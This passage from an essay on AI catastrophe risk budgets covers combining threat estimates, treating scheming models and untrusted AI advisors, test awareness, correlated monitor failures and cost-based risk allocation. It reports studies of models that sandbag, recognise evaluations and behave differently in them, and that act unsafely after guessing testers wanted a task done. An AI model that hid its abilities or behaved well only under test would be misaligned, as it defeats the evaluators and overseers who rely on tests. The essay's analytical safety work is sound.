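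Two other reviews cover automated AI research rather than misalignment. In May, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about this and expected the company to update the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

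Agreement on a phrase is also weaker than agreement on a number, because one party might mean 0.01% and the other 1%. The terms of a review matter too. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

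### What "very low" could mean in a 0.1% budget

In February, Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. These ratings are consistent with a total either under or over a budget of 0.1%. If "very low" means 0.01% and "low" means 0.03%, the four risks add up to 0.06%. If they mean 0.02% and 0.05%, the total is 0.11%.

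The same phrase can mean different probabilities in different fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Both ranges include risks far above 0.1%. In aviation, "extremely improbable" means about one in a billion per flight hour. Terms like these can work in a risk budget if someone publishes the probabilities they stand for.

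The event also needs a definition. Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that would greatly increase the chance of a later catastrophe, for example by half. Suppose such sabotage has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 3%. It then adds 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, to the risk of catastrophe. Entering the full 1% in the budget would overstate the risk a hundredfold, while counting only catastrophes during the deployment window might give zero, because the harm could come years later.

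### Five ways to fit scheming into one budget

In this invented example, the budget is 0.1% a year. The developer has bounded the risk from biological weapons at 0.02% and from cyberattacks at 0.03%, and allows 0.01% for unlisted threats. That leaves 0.04% for a catastrophe caused by a scheming model. Five experts estimate this risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1% and 1%.

| Treatment of scheming | Amount entered | Total | Decision |
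|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 0.03% | 0.09% | Deploy |
| Experts' mean | 0.23% | 0.29% | Do not deploy |
| Interval | 0.001% to 1% | 0.061% to 1.06% | Undecided |
| Reserve | 0.04% | 0.10% | Deploy |
| Pass-or-fail condition | Nothing | 0.06% plus an unknown amount | Deploy if the condition is met |
| No credit, and no other argument | 100% | Over 100% | Do not deploy |
| No credit, but a control argument limits the risk to 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.09% | Deploy |

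**Expert estimates** give a number, but here the decision depends on how the evaluator combines them. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is the mean, most of which comes from the expert who said 1%. Using the median would ignore how high that estimate is. However, the mean lets one badly mistaken expert block a deployment. The experts may never find out who was right about scheming, so evaluators can't rely on results to show which experts to trust, as they could in weather forecasting.

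**An interval** shows how much the experts disagree. It also shows how far better evidence would have to lower the upper end, from 1% to 0.04%, a factor of 25. But if the interval contains the limit, the evaluator needs a further rule to decide whether to deploy. The cautious rule of using the upper end lets the most pessimistic expert veto deployment.

**A reserve** is a share of the risk budget set aside for a threat before anyone has estimated its probability, so that the other threats can't use the whole budget. If the evaluator reserved 0.08% for scheming, the developer would have to reduce the risk from everything else from 0.06% to 0.02%, but the model would be no less likely to scheme. If the true risk from scheming were 0.5%, the total would be 0.52%, even though the budget listed 0.10%. A reserve is reasonable for planning, but treating it as an upper bound on the risk is misleading.

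**A pass-or-fail condition** takes scheming out of the sum. The developer might have to complete certain tests, keep monitoring in place and satisfy an outside reviewer. Feakins and colleagues recommend considering a rule from British safety law for AI. It requires the owner of a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule nobody has to invent a probability, but a company may be too quick to decide that a safeguard costs too much. With any pass-or-fail condition, the developer can claim only that the measured threats add up to 0.06% and that it has met a separate condition on scheming, not that it has met the 0.1% budget.

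**Giving no credit** means assuming that the model is scheming, as control arguments do. Nobody then has to estimate how likely scheming is, but the deployment depends entirely on limiting the harm a scheming model could do. This standard is very demanding. In the example, a scheming model could have at most a 0.04% chance of causing a catastrophe. If evaluators accepted Greenblatt's 3% as the probability of scheming, the limit would be about 33 times higher, at 1.3% (0.04% / 3%).

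The worst-case approach is the best choice when a developer has a credible control argument, because the result can go directly into the sum. When the developer has no such argument, using the pass-or-fail condition is more honest than giving a number nobody can defend. Regulators would then have to decide openly whether to accept a risk of unknown size.

### What aviation does about software

Aviation has accepted such a condition for decades, alongside its numerical limits. Its main software standard, DO-178C, assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst failure condition that an error in it could help cause.

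| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The objectives include tracing code to written requirements and testing it against them. At higher levels, people other than the programmers have to check more of the work. The standard does not assign a failure rate to any level. When engineers calculate that a failure condition has a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, they count failures of physical parts but not mistakes in the software.

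Engineers have good reasons for leaving software mistakes out of failure-rate calculations. Software doesn't wear out. A mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so its failure rate depends on how often those inputs occur, which may be hard to predict. Testing can't measure that rate at the level aviation needs. To show with 95% confidence that software fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand test rigs running nonstop would need more than 340 years. Careful development can remove many mistakes, and backup systems can protect against some that remain.

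The objection is that a level of rigor doesn't establish a probability of failure. Meeting 71 objectives shows how hard people looked for mistakes but not how many they missed. Level A adds only two objectives and more independent checking to level B, while the numerical limit for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter than the limit for hazardous ones. Nobody has shown that the extra work makes software 100 times safer. Some industries do use "safety integrity levels" to link rigor to target failure rates. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about these levels but think similar standards could still help AI developers.

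The aviation precedent supports keeping an unmeasured risk outside the sum if developers have to meet a demanding condition instead, but it gives less support to the conditions AI developers can meet today. Engineers can check aviation software line by line against written requirements. They can't do this with a neural network, because nobody writes its weights. A neural network might also behave better because it recognizes a test, which ordinary software doesn't do. And decades of flights would have exposed an aviation software process that was much too weak, whereas AI developers have no comparable record linking their precautions to the absence of scheming.

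A standard for AI could at least cover how a developer trains a model as well as how it tests the result. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, with testing as just one step. Under such a standard, some of what Anthropic disclosed in August would count against the company whatever its tests found. Mowshowitz lists cases in which the company exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look good. He also lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

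### Deference arguments

The same problem arises when AI advisors vouch for a system. An advisor can easily give a number, such as a 0.01% chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. But evaluators can rely on that estimate only if the advisor is competent and honest, and the advisor might itself be scheming.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the advisor is scheming, and that the new model would then carry a 5% risk. The overall risk is

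0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%

This is more than the 0.04% left in the example budget, and most of it comes from doubt about the advisor. Lowering the advisor's own estimate to zero would still leave 0.05%.

A track record would help show that an advisor is competent, but it would have to be very long. To support the claim that events rated at 0.01% are that rare, the advisor would need about 30,000 such forecasts, with none of the events happening. The forecasts would also have to be about questions people can check, and an advisor could answer those honestly while misleading people about whether another model is scheming.

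Most of the five treatments work for deference much as they do for scheming. For example, evaluators could pool the estimates of several advisors, though advisors with similar training may make the same mistake. Giving no credit is the exception, because a deference argument relies on the advisor's assurance, which is worthless if evaluators assume that the advisor is scheming. A control argument still provides a bound under that assumption.

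An untrusted advisor can still be useful as a critic. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, Claude questioned whether Anthropic had adequately dismissed the concern that its training might have taught models to do well on the alignment assessment. People can check an objection like this against the training records without trusting Claude, but they have no similar way to check an assurance that nothing is wrong.

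## One assumption under several arguments: that tests predict behaviour in use

A scheming model could affect more of a risk budget than the part assigned to scheming. If it hid its abilities during tests, the bound for biological weapons could be too low. If it refused harmful requests only when it suspected a test, the bound for misuse could also be too low. A model without hidden aims could cause the same errors if it recognized tests and acted differently in them.

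### Where the assumption enters

An inability argument fails if the model deliberately underperforms in tests (sandbagging), and a trustworthiness argument fails if the model behaves well only in tests. Arguments from safeguards depend partly on how often the model refused the red team's requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* includes, as a separate claim for the developer to defend, the assumption that the model's behavior in the evaluation is representative of its behavior in deployment. Elsewhere the assumption often goes unstated, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls it a "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks.

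Control arguments depend less on this assumption, because the developer already treats the model as hostile. But if the red team uses the model itself to carry out test attacks and the model holds back, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

### How well models recognize tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test (413 transcripts) or from real use (333). For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the difference. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

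These scores measure how well a model can recognize tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, but that holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model that hid its ability to recognize tests would get a low score, so the measurement relies on the assumption that evaluators want to check, that tests predict behaviour in use.

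Researchers also count how often models mention tests in their written reasoning, and the results vary widely. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioral audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which rose from 20% to 80% during the same model's training. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones.

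### Whether recognition changes behavior

*SayDo* (2026) tested AI models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspecting a test caused the whole difference, unsafe actions would be about 1.6 times as common when the model didn't suspect one. But the model may suspect a test most often when a task is blatantly dangerous, and may refuse such tasks whether or not it suspects one. Suspicion also didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, but decided that the testers probably wanted the task done, and did it.

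Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence of causation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic reduced signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used a similar method on open models. It explains that a model that recognizes a test can aim for a good result, but can also become more willing to follow harmful instructions because nothing real seems to be at stake.

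Tests can overstate risk as well as understate it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in use. When they suppressed every mention of tests in one model's reasoning, a 7% gap between tests and use remained. In a smaller experiment with another model, the remaining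 gap was 65.3%.

These results make it plausible that tests misjudge risk, but they don't establish how likely the error is to be large enough to matter for a catastrophe. An error factor of 1.6 would raise a bound of 0.01% to 0.016%, which a developer could cover with a safety margin. A model that behaves well except in a rare situation where it could do great harm is a much bigger problem, and experiments on ordinary unsafe actions reveal little about such models.

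### Five bounds that fail together

Suppose a safety case covers five threats, and all five arguments rely on tests. Each threat carries a 0.01% risk for the year if tests predict the model's behaviour in use, and a 2% risk if they don't. The evaluator thinks there is a 3% chance that they don't (these figures are invented).

| | Probability | Risk from each threat | Sum for five threats |
|---|---|---|---|
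| Tests predict behavior | 97% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Tests do not predict behavior | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Average over both cases | | 0.0697% | 0.3485% |

A developer who ignored the 3% chance that the assumption fails would report a total risk of 0.05%, half of a 0.1% budget. Including that chance raises the total to about 0.35%, of which 86% comes from the case in which the assumption fails. Better results on the same kind of tests would hardly help, because reducing each threat's 0.01% to zero would still leave 0.30%. To fit the budget, the developer would have to lower the chance of failure from 3% to 0.5%, or lower the risk each threat poses if the assumption fails from 2% to about 0.34%.

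### What correlation changes

The bounds can still be summed when they share an assumption, if each already includes the doubt about it. Five risks of 0.07% add up to 0.35% whether they rest on one assumption or on five unrelated ones, because averages always add. The 0.05%, however, bounds the risk only if tests predict behaviour, so it needs an extra term, like the one for stolen weights in the 2024 framework. The total is then 0.05% + 3% × 10%, which is also 0.35%.

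Correlation does change how the risk is distributed. The table compares the example with a safety case in which each threat has its own unrelated assumption, also with a 3% chance of failing.

| | One shared assumption | Five unrelated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average total risk | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Chance that nothing fails | 97% | 86% |
| Total risk if one assumption fails | 10% | 2.04% |

If a regulator required 95% confidence that the total risk was below 0.1%, the safety case with the shared assumption would pass and the other would fail. Both have the same average risk, but the one that passes is about five times as dangerous when an assumption fails. Sharing an assumption also means that evidence against it from one threat affects the bounds for all of them, so a developer that caught the model sandbagging on a biology test would have to revise all five.

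The example also shows why evaluators should not add 95th-percentile estimates, which are figures that the true risk has a 95% chance of not exceeding. Each threat has a 97% chance of posing a risk no higher than 0.01%, so its 95th percentile is 0.01%, and the five add up to 0.05%. But if the assumptions are unrelated, there is a 14% chance that at least one fails, so the 95th percentile of the total risk is 2.04%, about 40 times the sum.

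Adding percentiles can also overstate the total risk. If five unrelated estimates each followed a bell curve centered on 0.02%, with a 95th percentile of 0.03%, those percentiles would add up to 0.15%. The 95th percentile of the total would be only about 0.12%, because all five estimates are unlikely to be too low at once. Adding percentiles gives the right answer when the risks rise and fall together.

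The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recommends comparing mean values with its limits. In its guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, it notes that the mean in a typical nuclear risk analysis falls around the 70th to 80th percentile. In the example here, the mean for each threat is seven times the 95th percentile, so a regulator that looked only at the 95th percentile would miss most of the risk.

### Common causes and shared data

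Nuclear engineers face the same problem as aircraft designers when they multiply failure probabilities: a single event can disable several components. They call this common-cause failure. Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides, lists several ways to model it. In one of them, the beta-factor model, engineers assume that a fixed fraction of failures affects every component at once. If two monitors each miss 1% of attacks, and 10% of those misses have a shared cause, then

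P(both miss) ≈ 0.1 × 1% + (0.9 × 1%)² ≈ 0.108%

If the misses were independent, the probability would be 0.01%.

Multiplying failure probabilities can give the wrong answer even when components fail independently. Engineers often estimate the failure rates of several pumps from the same data, so an error in the estimate for one pump is repeated in the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and warns that modelling common-cause failure does not account for it.

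Let p be the uncertain failure probability of two identical components. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is p², and its average is

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

The variance measures how widely the plausible values of p are spread. It is positive whenever p is uncertain, so the mean of p² is greater than the square of the mean. In the NRC's example, a system fails if neither of two valves opens, and each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.15%. Squaring the mean gives 2.3 in a million, but the correct average is 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high.

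The gap widens as engineers add layers. Suppose a developer tests several monitors and finds that each misses 1% of attacks. The evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that real attacks differ so much from the test attacks that each monitor would miss 20%. Each monitor's mean miss rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%.

| Monitors that must all miss | Product of the mean miss rates | Correct average | Ratio |
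|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.084% | 0.409% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0.0024% | 0.080% | 33 |

Adding a third monitor cuts the risk by a factor of about 5, although it appears to cut it by a factor of about 34. A developer that ignored any route to catastrophe with a probability below 0.01% would also ignore this one, even though its correct average probability is eight times that cutoff. The NRC warns that analysts can make the same mistake when they discard rare combinations of failures.

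A shared error therefore matters most within a single threat's argument, where the developer multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chances that a monitor and then a human reviewer miss it. If all three figures come from tests that the model can recognize, all three may be too low. When evaluators add risks from separate threats, the same error leaves the average correct, though the NRC notes that it can still make the total look more certain than it is.

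*Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, estimates when analysts can ignore the effect. If the 95th percentile of a failure rate is three times its median, the error in the total risk stays below 10% as long as pairs of correlated components account for less than about 18% of the risk. For groups of three, the limit is about 3%. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the limit for pairs falls to about 2%. AI failure rates may well be that uncertain, and in a control argument with several layers, nearly all the risk may come from combinations of correlated components.

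### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An evaluator could account for every shared assumption and still miss a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability must also include the risk if the argument is flawed, as in the earlier calculation for the cyber template.

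In their example, a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and journals don't retract every paper with a serious mistake.

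In a real case, one analysis put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would create Earth-destroying matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The broader safety argument was flawed because it relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or visible stars, but people could only be alive to notice this in a place that had survived. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument. Their new estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the collider had not been dangerous even though the original argument was flawed.

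The problem is more obvious for smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far greater than that.

A flaw in a safety argument could also mean that the risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives an extremely low probability, there is almost no room for the true figure to be lower. Their point is weaker for an AI safety case that reports 0.05%, so an evaluator needs some reason to think the system would be more dangerous if the argument were wrong. For arguments that rely on tests, evidence that the model can recognize tests is such a reason.

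The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is very hard to estimate, so Ord and colleagues calculated how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety report had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

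### Giving the assumption its own line

A developer can state a shared assumption once and refer to it in every argument that depends on it. If each team writes its own version, the teams may give it different probabilities.

The budget can then have a separate line for the risk if the assumption fails. The bounds for the individual threats should leave out that risk, or it will count twice. Here is the earlier example with such a line, before and after some invented improvements:

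| Line in the budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five threats, if tests predict behavior | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Tests do not predict behavior | 3% × 10% = 0.30% | 1% × 3% = 0.03% |
| Total | 0.35% | 0.08% |

The developer might lower the 3% by making its tests more realistic, and the 10% by adding protections that don't depend on how the model behaved in tests, such as denying it access to sensitive systems. One person or team should be responsible for this line, because nobody working on a single threat has much reason to reduce a risk that affects all five.

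Evidence of different kinds helps more than extra tests of the same kind. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes tests in which researchers give a new model the opening parts of anonymized user conversations and let it continue them. Models suspect they are being tested about as often in these conversations as in ordinary use. But real conversations rarely include an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so the method is better at measuring common misbehavior than catastrophic misbehavior.

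Researchers can also look inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can use this method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

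The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis shows how one argument can back up another. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes should be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make them harmless. If that was wrong too, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

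The value of a second method depends on whether it would fail for the same reason as the tests. Suppose a second method would miss the problem 10% of the time, and the developer would withdraw the model if it learned that the tests were misleading. The chance of an undetected failure then falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the line in the budget falls from 0.30% to 0.03%. If the second method is another set of tests that the model can recognize, it might miss the problem 80% of the time, and the line would fall only to 0.24%.

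## A path-planning algorithm: dividing a failure budget by cost

A developer with reliable bounds and an agreed total still needs a rule for dividing that total among threats. Aviation regulators gave every failure condition an equal share, and the FAA's launch rules dropped shares and kept only the total. Robotics researchers developed a rule that gives larger shares to the risks that cost the most to reduce.

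Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, tested the algorithm on a simulated underwater vehicle that maps the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle gets more detailed data by traveling close to the seafloor, but currents can push it into the bottom. Ono and Williams limit the chance of a crash during the mission to 5% and look for the lowest path that meets the limit. They don't assign a penalty to a crash and weigh it against the value of the data, because they think any such penalty would be arbitrary when it is hard to compare a scientific discovery with the loss of a vehicle.

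The plan has 20 time steps. By the union bound, the chance of a crash during the plan is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so each step can have its own share of the 5%. A step's share determines how far above the seafloor the planned path must be at that step. If the vehicle's depth is uncertain by 10 meters (one standard deviation of a bell curve), a share of 0.25% requires at least 28 meters, and a share of 1% requires at least 23 meters.

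Ono and Williams use the example of a racing car to explain why the shares should differ. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but saves no time on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the permitted risk at the corners.

### Moving the unused shares

Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, works as follows:

1. Give each time step an equal share, here 0.25%.
2. Find the lowest path that respects all the safety margins.
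3. Identify the steps where the path stays clear of the margin. The actual risk there is below the share, often because the vehicle can't dive steeply enough to use it.
4. Lower those shares part of the way toward the actual risk.
5. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the path touches the margin.
6. Plan again with the new shares, and repeat until the path hardly improves.

Suppose the path touches the margin at five steps, such as those over an underwater peak, and the actual risk at each of the other 15 is 0.05%. In the main test, each share that isn't fully used moves 70% of the way toward the actual risk, so these 15 shares fall from 0.25% to 0.11%. That frees 2.1 percentage points, which raise the share for each of the five critical steps from 0.25% to 0.67% while the total stays at 5%.

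No round can make the plan worse, because the old path still fits the reduced shares and the larger shares only add options. But the algorithm does not calculate which critical step would benefit most from a larger share. It also stops once every step uses its whole share, even if a different division would allow a better path.

In a second 2008 paper, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, Ono and Williams measured how much this weakness matters. They compared the algorithm with two versions of a slower method, one of which would eventually reach the best division. Over 237 random problems, iterative risk allocation found plans with a slightly lower cost on average than either version found in 300 rounds. It took a third of a second, while the other two took 26 seconds or more.

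### How much better than equal shares?

In the underwater test, the algorithm's path averaged 55.2 meters above the seafloor, compared with 99.3 meters for an older method that spread risk evenly over the time steps. The older method also used a very cautious approximation, so dividing the risk unevenly explains only part of the difference. Ono and Williams also chart the algorithm's progress from equal shares of risk, apparently in a different run. The average height in that chart stays between 82 and 88, which suggests an improvement of at most 7%.

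*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with iterative allocation under a 3% limit on the chance of failure. The true chance of failure was far below the limit with equal shares and very close to it with iterative allocation.

Much of the improvement comes from taking risk that the equal shares had left unused. In the underwater test, the chance of a crash was below 0.001% with the older method and 3.7% with the new one. That is a good trade for an operator who is willing to accept a 5% chance of a crash. In an AI deployment, an unused share leaves the public safer than the budget requires, and an algorithm that uses it removes that extra safety.

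### The cheapest division for AI threats

To apply the idea to AI, suppose that reducing the risk from threat *i* to a share sᵢ costs

cᵢ × ln(1/sᵢ)

Under this formula, each halving of a threat's risk costs the same amount, about 0.69cᵢ. The formula measures cost from a starting risk of 100%. If the current risk is rᵢ, the remaining cost is cᵢ × ln(rᵢ/sᵢ). Starting from rᵢ subtracts a fixed amount from each threat's cost, so the cheapest division stays the same as long as no threat's share exceeds its current risk.

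A small increase x in threat 1's share saves about c₁x/s₁. If the developer takes x from threat 2, reducing that risk further costs about c₂x/s₂. Whenever the two rates differ, the developer can save money by moving some of the budget toward the threat with the higher rate. At the cheapest division, all the rates are therefore equal:

c₁/s₁ = c₂/s₂ = c₃/s₃

Each share must then be proportional to its cost. Because the shares add up to the budget B,

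sᵢ = B × cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

Suppose c is $1 million for biological weapons, $3 million for cyberattacks and $6 million for loss of control. A budget of 0.1% then divides into 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.06%. At these shares, lowering any of the three risks by another 0.001 percentage points would cost about $100,000.

The rule of equal marginal costs also holds for other cost curves, provided that each further reduction in risk costs more than the one before. The rule is harder to apply to real safeguards, because a developer either buys a new monitoring system or doesn't, and better protection for a model's weights can reduce several threats at once. The developer should compare the cost of such a shared safeguard with the total risk it removes, instead of assigning the whole cost to one threat.

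### Four rules applied to the same threats

The next two tables compare this rule with three others. All the inputs are invented.

| Threat | Current risk | c | Deaths in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.2% | $1 million | 50,000 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.7% | $3 million | 10,000 |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | $6 million | 200,000 |

Severity-weighted shares are smaller for deadlier threats, so that each threat contributes the same number of expected deaths. Every rule below uses the whole 0.1%, and the last two columns assume each risk equals its share.

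| Rule | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Cost | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.033% | 0.033% | 0.033% | $17.5 million | 87 |
| Proportional to current risk | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.01% | $23.0 million | 37 |
| Severity-weighted | 0.016% | 0.08% | 0.004% | $28.3 million | 24 |
| Least cost | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.06% | $15.5 million | 128 |

The least-cost rule allows the most risk from the threat that is hardest to reduce, which in this example is also the deadliest. Expected deaths would be higher than under equal shares even if the developer spent the savings on more safety. If it spent the full $17.5 million that equal shares cost, but divided the failure budget by cost, it could lower the total risk to 0.082%, but there would be about 105 expected deaths, compared with 87 under equal shares.

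The problem arises because the budget counts every catastrophe the same. If the limit is on expected deaths instead, the developer can equalize the cost of preventing one more expected death across threats. For a limit of 24 expected deaths, the cheapest shares are 0.0048% for biological weapons, 0.072% for cyberattacks and 0.0072% for loss of control. This costs $26.3 million, $2 million less than the severity-weighted rule, with the same expected deaths and a lower total probability of catastrophe (0.084%).

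That method needs a severity estimate for every threat, and it fails if any threat's severity is infinite, as Feakins and colleagues suggest it would be for an existential catastrophe. That threat's share of the risk budget would be zero, and no developer could meet that limit.

A separate limit for the worst outcomes avoids the problem. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small personal aircraft whose passengers want to pass through a scenic area on the way. The flight plan may have up to a 1% chance of failing to meet the passengers' goals, but at most a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The planner can't exceed the second limit to improve the passengers' chance of seeing the view. An AI developer could similarly set one budget for extinction and another for lesser catastrophes,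 and divide each among threats according to cost.

Dividing the budget in proportion to current risk is easy to explain, because each threat's risk must fall tenfold here. But it rewards teams for starting with high risk. The cyber team gets 0.07% because its risk is now 0.7%. If it had already reduced that risk to 0.1%, it would get only 0.025%. A team that expects this rule has a reason to delay safety work until the regulator has measured its risk. The regulator could reduce this incentive by using risk levels from an earlier date, or an outside standard for what a careful developer would have achieved by now.

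Dividing the budget equally costs $2 million more than the cheapest division, but it requires no estimates of cost, severity or current risk. That makes it hard to manipulate, although someone still has to decide what counts as one threat.

### Who reports the costs?

A developer or team can get a larger share under the least-cost rule by exaggerating its costs. Suppose the loss-of-control team reports a c of $12 million instead of $6 million. Its share rises from 0.06% to 0.075%, and its own spending falls from $3.1 million to $1.7 million. The other two teams must spend $1.9 million more between them. A regulator that sets shares for a whole company would face the same problem if the company exaggerated the costs of the threat it found hardest to control.

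Even a rough outside estimate of costs would help. The false report doubles one of the three costs but raises total spending by only $0.5 million, or about 3.5%. It also allows a higher risk of loss of control, which is more serious.

Another option is to charge for risk. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* uses a market to extend iterative risk allocation to groups of agents, such as several vehicles on one mission. In tâtonnement, a coordinator announces a price for risk, each agent states how much it would buy, and the coordinator adjusts the price until demand equals supply. In the example, the price would settle at $100,000 per 0.001 percentage points of risk.

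If the teams really paid this price, the loss-of-control team would pay $6 million for its share. If it exaggerated its costs, the price would rise, and it would pay $12 million to save $1.3 million on safeguards. But with only three teams, each could gain by understating its demand to keep the price down. Robots on a shared mission don't have this incentive, because their designers can program them to report honestly.

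Capping each threat's share of the risk budget limits the damage from false reports without requiring anyone to detect them. If no threat may have more than 0.04%, loss of control and cyberattacks each get that amount, and biological weapons get the remaining 0.02%. Total spending rises from $15.5 million to $16.4 million, while expected deaths fall from 128 to 94. The cap would be worth the extra spending here even if every team told the truth. It would also limit how much of the budget can go to the threat with the least reliable estimate.

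### A duty to go below the share

All four rules let a developer stop reducing risk once it reaches its shares. British safety law would not, because it requires risks to be made as low as reasonably practicable. Ziosi and colleagues say this duty covers a middle range, between risks that nobody can justify and risks low enough to accept. A share could mark the top of that range. The developer could not deploy if a risk exceeded its share, and would still have a duty to keep reducing a risk that was within it.

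The duty could change the result a lot. Halving the loss-of-control risk from its least-cost share of 0.06% to 0.03% would cost $4.2 million and prevent 60 expected deaths, or about $70,000 per death prevented. That cost would be hard to call grossly disproportionate. At an invented price of $10 million per life, the developer would have to keep reducing the risk until it was at most about 0.0003%, 200 times lower than its least-cost share.

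With these figures, the duty would determine how much the developer spends, and the share would matter only if the developer argued that further safeguards were too expensive. That argument would rest on the same cost estimates as the share, so a developer that exaggerated its costs could gain twice. Ziosi and colleagues note that in safety-critical industries, the case for releasing a product often includes a demonstration that its risks can't reasonably be reduced further. Such a requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, but someone independent still has to check the figures.

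The duty also conflicts with iterative risk allocation, which treats every unused share as available elsewhere. A developer could follow both by moving shares while it plans its safeguards, without weakening a safeguard just because the risk from that threat is below its share.

### Moving budget after the results are in

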